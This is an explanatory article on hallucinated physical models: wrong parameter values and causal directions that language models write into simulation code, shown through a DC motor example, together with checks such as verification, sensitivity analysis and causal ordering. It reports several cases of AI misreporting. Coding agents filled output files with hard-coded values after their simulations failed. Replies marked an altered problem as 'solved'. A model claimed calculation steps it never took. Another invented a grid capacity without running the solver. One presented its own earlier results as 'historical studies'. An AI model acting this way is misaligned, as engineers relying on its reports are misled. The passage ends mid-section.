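# Hallucinated physical models: how language models get parameters and causal dependencies wrong, and which checks find the errors

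## What a numerical physical model is and when it counts as hallucinated

A physical model is a set of equations, parameter values, boundary and initial conditions and limits that predicts how a physical system behaves, such as how fast a motor spins up or how much heat leaks through a wall. Engineers mostly write physical models as simulation code, and they often rely on the output before there is anything to measure. They now also ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write that code. The code often runs and produces a smooth, believable curve, but sometimes a number, a term or the direction in which one quantity drives another has no basis in the physical system. A model with such an error is a hallucinated physical model.

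A physical model includes its numbers as well as its equations. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) counts equations, boundary values, initial conditions and data together as the "mathematical model". So a language model that writes textbook equations but fills in the wrong resistance value has written a wrong physical model.

### One motor, two equations

A small direct-current (DC) motor has nearly all of these parts. The supply drives a current through a winding, the current turns the rotor, and the turning rotor generates a voltage of its own that opposes the supply. Two equations describe this:

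U = R i + L di/dt + k w

J dw/dt = k i − b w − load torque

| Symbol | Quantity | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| U | supply voltage | 24 V |
| R | resistance of the winding | 1 ohm |
| L | inductance of the winding, its opposition to a change of current | 0.5 mH |
| k | motor constant | 0.05 N m/A |
| J | moment of inertia of the rotor | 1e-4 kg m² |
| b | friction coefficient | 1e-4 N m s |
| load torque | torque that the driven machine takes from the shaft | 0 |
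| i | current, in amperes | follows from the equations |
| w | angular speed, in radians per second | follows from the equations |

The first line is Kirchhoff's voltage law, under which the supply voltage equals the sum of the voltage drops around the circuit. R i is the drop across the resistance, L di/dt the drop across the inductance, and k w the opposing voltage from the rotor (back-EMF). The second line is Newton's law for rotation. The torque k i speeds the rotor up, while friction and the load slow it down. Auburn University's *Modeling DC Motors* explains that the model needs two equations because the motor stores energy in two independent places, the inductor and the spinning rotor, and knowing the current is not enough to determine the speed. A simulation also needs initial conditions, here zero current and zero speed. Boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the edges of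 a region, are needed only when a quantity varies through space, like the temperature across the motor's casing.

The constant k appears twice because the back-EMF constant and the torque constant must be equal when both are in SI units. Lecture notes from Purdue University derive this from the power balance. The back-EMF takes the electrical power (k w) i out of the circuit, and the shaft receives the mechanical power (k i) w. These powers must be equal, so the two constants must be equal too.

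Left running, the motor settles. Current and speed stop changing, both derivatives are zero, and the second equation reduces to k i = b w, or i = b w / k. Putting that into the first equation gives U = (R b / k + k) w, and therefore

w = 24 / (0.002 + 0.05) = 461.5 rad/s,

which is about 4,400 revolutions per minute. The current is 0.0001 × 461.5 / 0.05 = 0.923 A. The supply delivers U i = 22.15 W, of which R i² = 0.85 W heats the winding and b w² = 21.30 W goes to friction.

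L and J have dropped out of this calculation, so an inductance of 5 mH instead of 0.5 mH would give exactly the same 461.5 rad/s. The mistake shows only at switch-on. If we solve the equations over time with the base values, the current peaks at about 23 A within two or three milliseconds, before the rotor has gained much speed. With 5 mH, it peaks later, at about 19.5 A.

The base values are realistic in size. *DC permanent-magnet motor* (Stolp, 2004) lists 0.12 N m/A, 2.7 ohms and 0.45 mH for a teaching-laboratory motor. Its friction coefficient, however, is 0.012 N m s, which is 120 times the base value. That value is right for Stolp's motor, but in the base motor it would reduce the speed to 83 rad/s and raise the no-load current to almost 20 A. A parameter value is right or wrong only for a particular system, so a number that looks like a motor's friction coefficient may still be wrong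 for the motor being modelled.

### Where the digits come from

A language model writes text one piece at a time, where a piece may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given everything before it, then picks one and appends it. It produces "461.5" by the same procedure as "the motor". That procedure does not guarantee that the two equations were solved first.

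Schoolbook addition works from right to left, carrying along the way, but language models write from left to right, so they have to produce the leading digit before the carries are known. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested three language models and found that they look only one digit ahead to predict a carry, which fails when the carry starts further to the right.

Language models do sometimes calculate, however. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that different groups of artificial neurons handle different digit positions in simple sums. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how the company's language model Claude added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described carrying the one. When asked for the cosine of a large number,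 Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

Those findings are about older language models on small sums, and newer models are far better at engineering arithmetic. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 language models 25 hard mechanics problems, and scores ranged from 0 to 25 correct. The digits may well be right, but right and wrong digits look alike, and the model generates the accompanying explanation the same way it generates the digits.

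### A definition and four hard cases

A physical model is hallucinated when a language model presents it as valid even though part of it is wrong and unsupported by the request, the data, a source or a correct derivation.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination more broadly, as inaccurate internal modelling of the world that becomes visible to the user. It asks evaluators to state which reference "world" they judge against and which source takes precedence when two conflict. *HalluWorld* (2026) built a benchmark on this idea. The best language models it tested were nearly perfect at reporting what they had directly observed but still unreliable at predicting the effects of a cause. Stating the reference is useful for physical models too. But suppose a language model faithfully copies a motor's resistance from a misprinted datasheet. Under the broader definition,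 the verdict depends on whether the datasheet or the motor is the reference. Under the narrower one, this is an inherited error. The physical model is wrong, but the language model had support for the value, and the datasheet needs correcting.

Under the narrower definition, a deliberate simplification is not a hallucination if a derivation supports it for the intended use and the user knows about it. Suppose a language model drops the term L di/dt from the equations for the base motor and tells the user so. The current responds in about half a millisecond and the speed in about forty milliseconds, so a user who cares only about the speed loses almost no accuracy, even though the shortened equation is strictly false. NASA requires its engineers to record such simplifications, with the reasons for them and their consequences for the intended use. If the user is instead designing the electronics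 that switch the supply thousands of times a second, the inductance determines how far the current swings in each cycle, and leaving out the same term without telling the user would make the physical model hallucinated.

The next case is an estimate labelled as one. The datasheet doesn't list the friction coefficient b, so the language model writes 1e-4 and remarks that it has assumed this value and that someone should measure it. If the true value is 3e-4, the assumption was poor, but the user was not misled. However, the label has to reach whoever uses the number, and it often gets lost. Yang and Wang also posed 30 mechanics problems that they had made physically impossible, and required each reply to end in "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent language models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the reply stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and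 marked the original as "solved". Five of those 11 disclosed the correction only in prose. An engineer who reads the prose learns about the correction, but a program that reads only the status receives a hallucination, because the original problem was never solved. The assumed friction coefficient also becomes a hallucination once somebody pastes "b = 1e-4" into a script without the remark.

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs by themselves, to reproduce the numbers in 30 published physics papers from scratch. In one task, a missing factor of the imaginary unit turned an entire array of results into "not a number". This is an ordinary bug, because nobody could mistake the output for a valid prediction. In another task, on how a strong laser field strips electrons from atoms, an agent described the equations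 correctly but reversed a threshold condition in the code, which excluded the most important ionisation channels. Qiu and colleagues note that errors of this sort often let the code run to the end, and such cases fully meet the definition of a hallucinated model.

A crash can also lead to a hallucination. In several tasks, the agents' simulations failed or ran too slowly, and the agents then filled the output files with hard-coded values or fitted curves. One agent had written most of a respectable quantum simulation, but its plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew exponential decays from hard-coded constants. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

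The hardest case is a correct value reached by a wrong route. If the language model guesses b = 1e-4 and happens to be right, nothing in the physical model is wrong, so nothing in it is hallucinated. No measurement on the motor could distinguish the lucky guess from a value that somebody looked up, and a definition that counted true values as hallucinated could not be tested against the world. But a lucky guess gives us no reason to trust the language model's next value. The same applies to a faked derivation. Anthropic found that Claude, when given a hint about an answer, sometimes worked backwards to intermediate steps that would lead to it. If the hint is right, the answer is correct, but the steps are not evidence for it.

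However, a model can produce a correct output and still be hallucinated because a parameter or equation inside it is wrong. The motor model with 5 mH, for example, predicts the correct steady speed. Qiu and colleagues report a full-scale example from nuclear physics. The task required equations in which the particles jointly create the field they move in, but the agent solved for a single particle in a fixed field. Binding energies and radii came out reasonably well. The energies of individual particles, which depend on the part the agent left out, were off by 6 to 14 MeV, while the benchmark allowed an error of 0.5 MeV.

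### Which hallucinations damage science

The definition classifies physical models by whether they are wrong and unsupported, not by how much harm they cause. Rathkopf (2025) considers the question of harm in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, using the examples of AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, and GenCast, which forecasts weather. Neither is a language model, but the argument is general enough to be relevant here.

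Rathkopf argues that an output is hallucinated if it misrepresents the thing under study, which depends on how people read it. An artificial photograph of a cat is false as a portrait of some existing cat but accurate as a sample of what cats look like. This account answers two arguments that hallucination is inevitable. The first is that training data cover too few of the possibilities. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so a generative system must keep producing outputs where its data give little guidance. The second is that real data lie in clusters, and a system that interpolates will sometimes land in the empty space between them. Rathkopf grants that these things happen but denies that they are the problem. Both arguments measure hallucination by distance from the training data, and genuine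 discoveries are also far from the training data, so a filter that discarded every unusual output would discard them too.

Rathkopf calls a hallucination "corrosive" when it changes the conclusions someone draws, does not come from a deliberate simplification, and occurs where nobody has a method for anticipating it. On this account, the same model of the 5 mH motor is harmless to someone who wants the steady speed but may be corrosive to someone choosing a fuse.

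The condition about anticipation means that an error can stop being corrosive without anyone fixing it. This is odd but seems correct. If engineers knew that a certain language model often gets inductances wrong and hardly ever resistances, they would check the inductances and carry on. It is therefore useful to find out which parts of a physical model go wrong and which checks catch the errors. What we learn about one language model may not apply to others, though. Five language models that solved between 13 and 19 of Yang and Wang's 25 problems differed widely in how many of the 30 impossible problems they rejected, from 3 to 28.

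Rathkopf is optimistic about AlphaFold and GenCast because of the working practices around them. AlphaFold's training penalises impossible geometry, such as atoms that sit too close together, and the system attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure. GenCast produces many forecasts, and forecasters can treat disagreement among them as a warning. Rathkopf leaves the case of general-purpose systems open, and a language model that writes motor equations does not automatically have these safeguards. One could ask it for a motor's inductance twenty times and look at the spread, but if many texts get the value wrong in the same way, the model might repeat that error every time. Penalties for impossible values have to come from checks outside the language model.

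In the philosopher Eamon Duede's view, hallucinations matter less because AI belongs to discovery. It suggests hypotheses that later experiments justify or refute, so a hallucination is just another bad guess. Rathkopf replies that people act on the outputs before any test, as when backcountry skiers plan their day with GenCast forecasts. This reply is even stronger for physical models. Engineers simulate largely to avoid building and testing every variant, so many predictions will never be tested by experiment.

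Some critics object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind perceiving things that are not there, and generative AI, as Rathkopf says, does not consciously perceive anything. Rathkopf keeps the word because people already use it and a new one would add to the confusion. Anthropic's researchers sometimes use other terms. They call the cosine given without any calculation "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of answering without caring whether the answer is true, and they use "confabulate" for giving a plausible but untrue reply about an unfamiliar name. Qiu and colleagues write of "data fabrication". Each of these alternatives describes how the output came about, or even the attitude behind it. An engineer with a page of code can observe neither, but can investigate whether the inductance is wrong and whether anything supports it.

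### Verification and validation

Engineers had two procedures for deciding whether to trust a simulation long before language models wrote any. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes them. VVUQ stands for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Numerical verification concerns the mathematics. Its first half, code verification, tests the program on a problem with a known solution to see whether the error shrinks at the expected rate as the grid or time step gets finer. The second half, solution verification, estimates the numerical error in the result of interest, usually by repeating the run with finer steps. For the motor, this means halving the time step and checking whether the speed stays at 461.5 rad/s.

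Validation tests a model's physics by comparing its predictions with measurements taken under conditions like those of the intended use. For the motor, this means measuring the shaft's speed with a tachometer. ASME warns that systems engineers use the words "verification" and "validation" for other concepts.

The motor model with the wrong inductance can pass both verification and validation. Finer time steps don't change the result, because the computer is already solving the equations it was given very accurately, and the measured steady speed agrees with the prediction. Yet the code contains a value that its author never intended. Measuring the switch-on current would expose the disagreement, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether the intended physical model was wrong or the code had departed from it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the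 Wrong Physics* that verification and validation both assume the input file states the equations its author had in mind, and that this assumption fails for a large share of the runnable files that language models write.

ASME defines code verification as determining whether a program correctly implements the mathematical model. For a short script, a good way to find a wrong sign is to write the equations down first, work out a known solution from them and test the finished code against it. With a general-purpose simulator, the developers run such tests on the solver, but a user supplies the equations later in an input file. The solver solves whatever equations the file contains, so the developers' tests won't reveal a wrong sign there.

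Some definitions of verification are wider. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* requires that the implementation match the developer's "conceptual description", and NASA requires compliance with specifications. Under these definitions, verification includes comparing the code with the intended equations. But both definitions assume that the developer has such a description. When a language model writes the code, the only human-written description may be a request of a few sentences. Somebody has to turn that request into a specification with every equation, condition and value before the code can be checked against it. If the language model also writes the specification, the specification can contain the same mistake as the code.

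## Parameter values: recalled, calculated, estimated or invented

Suppose a user names a type of small motor, gives its no-load speed and current at 24 V, and asks a language model for a simulation. The language model writes a script with the values of the base motor, which it may have obtained in five different ways. It copied the 24 V from the request. It recalled the resistance of 1 ohm from a datasheet in its training text. It calculated the motor constant from the steady-state voltage equation, k = (24 − 1 × 0.923) / 461.5 = 0.05. It estimated the moment of inertia from typical values for rotors of that size. It invented the inductance of 0.5 mH because the script would not run without a value.

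In the script, each kind of value appears as a name, an equals sign and a number, but each needs different evidence. A copied value needs a matching line in the request, a recalled value needs a reference, and a calculated value needs a derivation that someone can repeat. An estimate needs a range and some reason to trust that range. A filled-in value has no support until somebody measures it or looks it up. The language model's own account of how it got a value is weak evidence, since Claude said it had added numbers by carrying the one when it had used a different method.

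### Copied values

A text search can show that a number appears in the request, but neither the search nor a reply that quotes the number shows that the physical model depends on it in the right way. *CARAT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about crystal structures. Each question came with four lists of neighbouring atoms and a pointer to the list that held the answer. The researchers then redirected the pointer to another list and changed nothing else. The language model quoted the pointer, but it gave the same answer to both versions of the question in 95.6% of 882 pairs. After training on similar questions, it gave the same answer in only 0.11% of pairs.

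The pointer was a relation, but the same method works for numbers. A user can ask for the motor at 24 V and again at 12 V, and see which values in the script change.

A model that copies values from the user's question can also copy the user's mistakes. Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025), in *AGAPI-Agents*, put a false statement into each of 20 questions about materials, for example that silicon has a band gap of 5 eV. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can conduct, and silicon's is about 1.1 eV. A keyword search found signs of an objection in only half of the replies.

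### Recalled values

The melting temperatures of the chemical elements should be easy to recall, because many texts list them. In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) asked small open language models for them. The prompt first gave the value of pi and the melting temperature of ice, to set the format. The language model continued the text with its most probable words, up to 20 tokens, and a program compared the number with a database of the elements. Among three language models with 1, 2 and 3 billion weights, the larger ones reproduced more values correctly.

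All three also gave melting temperatures for helium, which does not freeze at normal pressure at any temperature, and for elements that decay too quickly for their melting points to be measured. This was partly due to the prompt, because both of its examples ended in a number. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest telling the language model to write "NaN", which programmers use for a missing number, where no value exists.

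When a value is roughly right, it is harder to tell whether the language model recalled it or estimated it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, distinguish the two by checking the digits. Suppose the true value is 4.37 and the answer begins with 4. A language model that recalls the value will nearly always give 3 as the next digit, while one that is estimating will do so about one time in ten. They ran this test on nine language models, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, without giving them any example values.

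| Property | First three digits right | Second digit right when the first is | Third digit right when the first two are | Median correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 1.00 |
| Boiling point (from Wikipedia) | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% | 0.88 |
| Solubility in water | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.78 |
| Preference for fat over water | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.39 |
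| Energy to split a molecule into atoms | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.01 |
| Antiviral potency | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.37 |

The antiviral data came out after the language models were trained, so the models could not have recalled it, and the digits after the first are random. For solubility, those digits are also random, but the correlation is 0.78. The language models could judge fairly well which molecules dissolve better than others without having memorized the measured values, though Busch and colleagues note that the test cannot exclude approximate recall. (The 17.8% in the fifth row comes from true values that cluster around certain second digits.) A solubility given to three digits may therefore have only one informative digit to use in a physical model.

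The same study hid information in six steps. The researchers replaced the property's name with a general label, flipped and rescaled the values, and finally scrambled the notation for the molecules. For the boiling points, hiding the name only lowered the share of relevant cases with a correct second digit from 87% to 83%, presumably because example values in the prompt gave the property away. Recall fell to chance only after all six steps.

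Disguising what the numbers represented sometimes improved the predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given 1,000 examples of the energy needed to split a molecule, reached a correlation of 0.06 when it was told what the numbers represented and 0.44 when it was not. Wrong prior knowledge had apparently interfered with its use of the data. In 19 of 27 combinations of language model and property, predictions were worse with 60 measured examples than with none, and in 21 of 27 they were better with 1,000 examples than with 60. A few measurements pasted into a request may therefore not override a wrong value recalled from memory.

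Engineers more often need the properties of steam, air and refrigerants. In *ThermoQA*, Düzkar (2026) asked six language models 110 questions about these properties, without tools, and generally accepted values within 2% of the correct one. Scores ranged from 85.2% to 97.9%. On ten questions about water above its critical point, where liquid and vapour are no longer distinct, they ranged from 45% to 89.5%. For water at 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, one language model gave an enthalpy (roughly, the energy a fluid carries) of 1,887 kJ/kg, which is 27% below the correct value of 2,585.8 kJ/kg. Düzkar attributes such errors to language models recalling the round-numbered entries of printed steam tables and interpolating between them, which fails where the property changes steeply.

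Düzkar also set problems about components such as turbines and compressors. The language models scored 75 to 98% on problems with water and 44 to 63% on problems with the refrigerant R-134a, which training text covers far less. Refrigerants are harder partly because enthalpy has no natural zero. Tables measure it from different reference points, so a value that is correct in one table can be wrong in a physical model that uses another reference point. The language models gave offset values even when the question specified the reference point.

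Recall also fails when the system differs from the one in the textbook. Lee and colleagues asked a language model for the band gaps of 57 crystals with deliberate defects. Without tools, its answers stayed near the textbook values for the perfect crystals, with an average error of 1.86 eV relative to a specialised prediction program. A recalled catalogue resistance would likewise be wrong for a motor that somebody has rewound with thinner wire.

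### Calculated values

Correct arithmetic still gives a wrong result if an input value is wrong. If the language model had recalled a resistance of 2 ohms instead of 1, the formula at the start would have given a motor constant of k = 0.048, which is 4% too low.

Düzkar measured how errors spread in problems about whole power and refrigeration cycles. Engineers first work out the state in which a fluid would leave an ideal machine, then correct it for the real one. Errors in these two steps had a correlation of 0.94, so they nearly always occurred together. To correct the ideal work, engineers multiply it by the efficiency for a turbine, because a real turbine delivers less work than an ideal one, and divide it by the efficiency for a compressor, because a real compressor needs more. Language models often multiplied in both cases, which at an efficiency of 82% makes the calculated compressor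 work a third too small (0.82² = 0.67).

In some replies, the turbine work did not equal the difference between the two enthalpies given in the same reply, an error a program can catch with one subtraction. In preliminary runs, access to a program for fluid properties raised lookup scores to nearly 100% but barely changed scores on whole cycles. A lookup tool can therefore correct misremembered values, but to correct a wrong formula, someone has to repeat the derivation or at least run it as code.

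### Filled-in values

In Düzkar's test, the language models lost points mostly by leaving out steps. When they attempted a step, they were usually within 2% of the correct value. On an exam, a model can skip a step instead of making up a value, but simulation code needs a number for every parameter before it can start.

In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) describes a system that assesses new connections to an electricity grid. A language model reads the request, extracts the location, the power and the type of equipment, and calls simulation programs. When one of these details was missing, early versions sometimes assumed a default and went ahead. The system responded correctly to 2 of 15 incomplete requests. Shamseldein then added a fixed rule that makes the system ask for missing details before it runs anything, and it responded correctly to all 15.

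The system produced its worst number even though the user's question was complete. The user asked for the maximum load at node 14 of a standard 118-node test grid, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without calling the solver. That is about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW. Such a limit depends on the whole network, and the system has a tool to find it. The tool tries a load, simulates the voltages, the line loadings and the failure of single components, and then narrows the search, taking eight or nine rounds to find the limit to within 1 MW. DeepSeek-R1 instead made up a number of the kind that this search might have returned.

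Shamseldein added three safeguards in response. The instructions now forbid the language model from giving grid values that no simulation produced. A conventional program recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the solver, so the language model cannot answer them itself. A scanner searches each reply for phrases like "X MW" and adds a warning if no simulation ran.

It is hard to say how much these safeguards help. Shamseldein switched off the solver routing and the scanner and asked both DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 eight capacity questions. Both models called the solver every time, so the original failure did not recur even without the safeguards. Eight questions are too few to show that the failure is rare. The scanner would also miss an invented value next to a simulated one, because it checks only whether a simulation ran during the exchange, not whether a particular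 number came from it.

Language models also fill in missing material properties. Lee and colleagues asked a model about 30 materials that were not in their database, some with fictional catalogue numbers and others with chemically implausible formulas. Without tools, the model invented a value for 8 of them. With access to the database, which returns an explicit blank for an unknown material, it invented a value for 1. Another 9 replies without tools and 12 with the database were too vague to classify.

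### Estimated values and their ranges

Unlike a filled-in value, an estimate has some basis, such as experience with similar systems. It should come with a range. A language model's ranges can be tested by asking it to estimate many quantities whose true values are known. About 95 of every 100 of its 95% ranges should contain the true value.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models 400 questions of this kind. The models' ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. All the questions concerned population statistics, such as personality traits by country, health survey results, and pay, so the figures are little direct evidence of how well a language model can bracket a friction coefficient.

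Other tests show smaller gaps in the same direction. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested back-of-the-envelope estimates.

It found that the share of ranges containing the true value levelled off well below the target, even when the language models expressed more confidence. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked language models for 90% ranges on forecasting questions and let them search for information. Their ranges contained the outcome in 61.5 to 79.1% of cases, and newer generations mostly did better.

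In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) ran the test closest to engineering. They asked language models how strongly various features affect an outcome, using datasets on house prices, concrete, air quality and other subjects. Depending on the dataset, the models' 95% ranges contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients. These are coefficients in statistical formulas, so a comparable test on inductances or activation energies would be more useful to an engineer.

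Ranges that are too narrow can be widened if some true values are available. Hobor and colleagues did this with a method called conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they measured how far the truth lay from the estimate, as a multiple of the width of the stated range. They then chose the multiple that would have covered 95% of those cases and applied it to the remaining questions, where the widened ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Suppose the multiple is 3 and a language model estimates a motor's inductance at 0.5 mH, with a range from 0.45 to 0.55 mH. The width is 0.1 mH, so the corrected range runs from 0.2 to 0.8 mH. A workshop that has measured a few dozen motors could do this for its own estimates. The 95% would then be an average over similar motors, with no guarantee for a particular one.

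Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers to the same question was no closer to the truth than a single answer. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and language models from different companies, so averaging did not cancel them out. Much of the shared error arose because the language models gave the effect of each feature on its own, when the formula needed its effect with the other features held constant. For example, heavier cars use more fuel partly because they also have larger engines, so an estimate of weight's effect that includes the effect of engine size will be wrong in the same way every time.

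### Sources, tables and plausible ranges

The most direct check is to record a source for every value. A useful entry for the motor would give the resistance as 1 ohm, name the datasheet and page, and add the temperature at which the value holds, because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree. A winding 60 degrees warmer therefore has about 24% more resistance. An assumed value should be marked as assumed in its entry, and the entry should stay attached to the number when somebody copies it into another script.

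A language model can invent a source as easily as a value, so a person or a program has to open the source and find the number there. A subtler error is to misdescribe where a real number came from. Shamseldein's system stores earlier results, and its language model sometimes presented a simulation from the same conversation as "historical studies", which made the number seem to have independent support when it had none.

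A language model can misreport a value even after looking it up. For band gaps and for stiffness under pressure, Lee and colleagues' system reported exactly what the database returned. For the temperatures at which 13 materials become superconducting, the reported values differed from the retrieved ones by 3.56 K on average, because the language model sometimes substituted a value from memory. Having a program copy the value from the table into the script is safer.

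Reference tables have errors too. The database in that study holds values from quantum-mechanical calculations, some of which are systematically off. Looking values up reduced the average error relative to measurements from 7.88 to 5.73 GPa for stiffness, but raised it by 40% for band gaps and more than fivefold for superconducting temperatures. For the superconductor magnesium diboride, the database lists 32.7 K, while experiments give about 39 K, a figure that many texts repeat. So the record should also show whether a tabulated value was measured or computed. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, searching the open web instead of a chosen table made estimates worse overall.

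Where no table exists, checking whether a value lies in a plausible range still catches gross errors. When Busch and colleagues asked for the energies of molecules whose true values lie between −500 and −2,500 kcal/mol, common wrong answers were around 100 or had the wrong sign, which a range check would reject. But a range check would have missed most of the other errors in this section. The 127 MW lies within a search range of 0 to 500 MW, and water can have an enthalpy of 1,887 kJ/kg, though not at that temperature and pressure. The range also has to come from a source other than the language model's stated confidence, which would usually make it too narrow.

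### Which values deserve the effort

Tracing every number to its source takes time, and some numbers matter far more than others. The rate of many chemical reactions is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, T the absolute temperature and R, in this formula, the gas constant of 8.314 J/(mol K). With E = 200 kJ/mol at 1000 K,

E/RT = 200,000 / (8.314 × 1000) = 24.06.

If a language model writes 180 kJ/mol instead of 200, the exponent changes by 2.406, and the simulated reaction runs about eleven times too fast, since exp(2.406) is about 11. With 220 kJ/mol it runs about eleven times too slowly. At 500 K, the same 10% error in E would change the rate by a factor of about 120. Even a value 2% too low, which would have counted as correct in Düzkar's test, makes the reaction 62% too fast. Calculating the rate to within a factor of two requires knowing E to within about 2.9%.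 A 10% error in the constant in front of the exponential changes the rate by only 10%.

Sensitivity analysis finds out such things systematically. The simplest version changes one parameter at a time and records how the results respond. For the base motor, an increase of 10% in each parameter has these effects:

| Parameter raised by 10% | Steady speed | No-load current | Peak current at switch-on |
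|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance R | −0.4% | −0.4% | −8.6% |
| Inductance L | 0 | 0 | −0.3% |
| Motor constant k | −8.5% | −16.8% | −0.7% |
| Moment of inertia J | 0 | 0 | +0.3% |
| Friction coefficient b | −0.4% | +9.6% | below 0.1% |

Someone who needs the motor's steady speed should look up the motor constant and can keep the language model's value for the inductance. For choosing a fuse, the resistance is the first value to check.

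The table can mislead because it changes every parameter by the same 10%, although some are more uncertain than others. A datasheet usually gives the resistance to within a few percent, while a friction coefficient from memory may belong to a different motor. A 10% change in friction hardly affects the speed, but using the value for Stolp's motor would slow the base motor drastically. It is therefore better to vary each parameter over the range in which it might really lie. Changing one parameter at a time also misses cases where two errors reinforce each other, so the usual practice is to vary several at once as well.

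### When an estimate is a good starting point

Engineers can still use estimates from language models. A first simulation needs a value for every parameter, and a language model can supply an estimate in seconds. If the sensitivity analysis then shows that the result hardly depends on a parameter, a rough value is enough. For well-documented materials, as in the superconductor example, the values a language model recalls can even be closer to experiment than those in a database of computed values.

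Estimates can also help when measurements exist but are few. Zou and Liu tested this by fitting statistical formulas to only 20 data points. They started from a language model's guesses and let the data correct them. Compared with the best standard method, which starts from zero, the guesses improved predictions by 1.7 to 7.4% on six of 18 problems from public collections, made little difference on eight, and made predictions 8.8 to 57% worse on four.

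Three further problems were based on known formulas. Two were physical: the pressure drop in a pipe and the speed at which a small particle sinks in a fluid. The prompt described the situation without giving the formula. The language model got the direction of every real influence right and assigned exactly zero to every irrelevant quantity, but it got the sizes of the influences wrong. With 20 data points, its guesses improved predictions on two of the three problems and made no difference on the third. With 50 data points, they no longer helped. These tests used a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might well estimate the sizes better.

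The benefit seems to depend on recognisable names. When Zou and Liu replaced the names of the features with labels like "feature_1", the language models defaulted to guesses at or near zero. The guesses did harm on four problems, two of which used artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated. The weight given to the guess also matters. When the researchers determined this weight from the data instead of the language model's stated uncertainty, the harm from wrong guesses fell to about a quarter in a test with random true values. Fitting parameters to measurements has its own difficulties, but it can correct a wrong starting value, which a script that uses no data cannot do.

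## Cause and effect among physical quantities

A script for the base motor can contain the right value for every parameter and still predict the wrong response when somebody changes one of them. The equation U = R i + k w means that the voltages around the circuit add up, and we can rearrange it as i = (U − k w) / R. Neither form shows whether the voltage drives the current or the current drives the voltage. That depends on which of them somebody sets from outside.

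Suppose we double the resistance to 2 ohms by wiring a 1-ohm resistor in series with the winding. If the power supply holds the voltage at 24 V, the speed falls from 461.5 to 24 / (0.004 + 0.05) = 444.4 rad/s. Many laboratory supplies can hold the current constant instead. At a fixed 0.923 A, the torque k i doesn't change, so friction still balances it at 461.5 rad/s. The supply raises its voltage by 1 × 0.923 = 0.92 V to push the same current through the extra resistor. Whether more resistance slows the motor therefore depends on whether the supply holds the voltage or the current fixed, even though the motor and its equations are the same in both cases.

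### Simon's causal ordering

Herbert Simon's *Causal Ordering and Identifiability* (1953) shows how to find the direction of causation in a set of equations. You write one equation for each mechanism and mark the quantities set from outside the system. You then solve the smallest group of equations that has as many unknowns as equations, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. A quantity found in a later step depends on the earlier quantities in its equation, but not the reverse.

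When the motor runs at a steady speed with a fixed current, the speed is the only unknown in the torque equation k i = b w, so that equation determines it. The voltage is then the only unknown left in the voltage equation. The causal order is therefore current, speed, voltage. The resistance appears only in the voltage equation, so changing it cannot affect the speed.

With a fixed voltage, both equations contain both unknowns, current and speed, so we have to solve them together. The resistance affects both unknowns, and the procedure gives no causal direction between them. This is correct, because in a running motor the current drives the speed and the back-EMF limits the current. They follow an order in time only at switch-on, when the current rises first and the speed follows.

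Yumi Iwasaki and Simon applied the procedure to physical devices in *Causality in Device Behavior* (1986), which sets out the assumptions needed to trace a disturbance through a device in equilibrium. Each equation has to describe one mechanism. The formula w = U / (R b / k + k) gives the correct speed at a fixed voltage, but it combines the equations for the circuit and the rotor. The combined formula alone is not enough to work out what happens when the supply holds the current constant instead of the voltage.

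Program code makes this mistake easy. The line `i = (U - k*w)/R` computes the current from the voltage, even if the real supply regulates the current. If a user asks for a simulation of the motor "at 24 V and 0.923 A", the language model has to choose which value to hold fixed. Both choices give the same steady state, so the error appears only when somebody changes the resistance or the load. A specification should therefore list the externally set quantities next to the equations.

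### Causes and effects in two production plants

Real plants have many more quantities than a motor. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 100 questions to test how well language models reason about such systems. Many of the questions are about two plants. The first is a real glass-processing plant with three automated cells, which apply primer, foam the polyurethane, and trim and inspect the product. The second is a simulated factory that moves goods through seven stages, from arrival to dispatch, with conveyors and robots that can fail in various ways.

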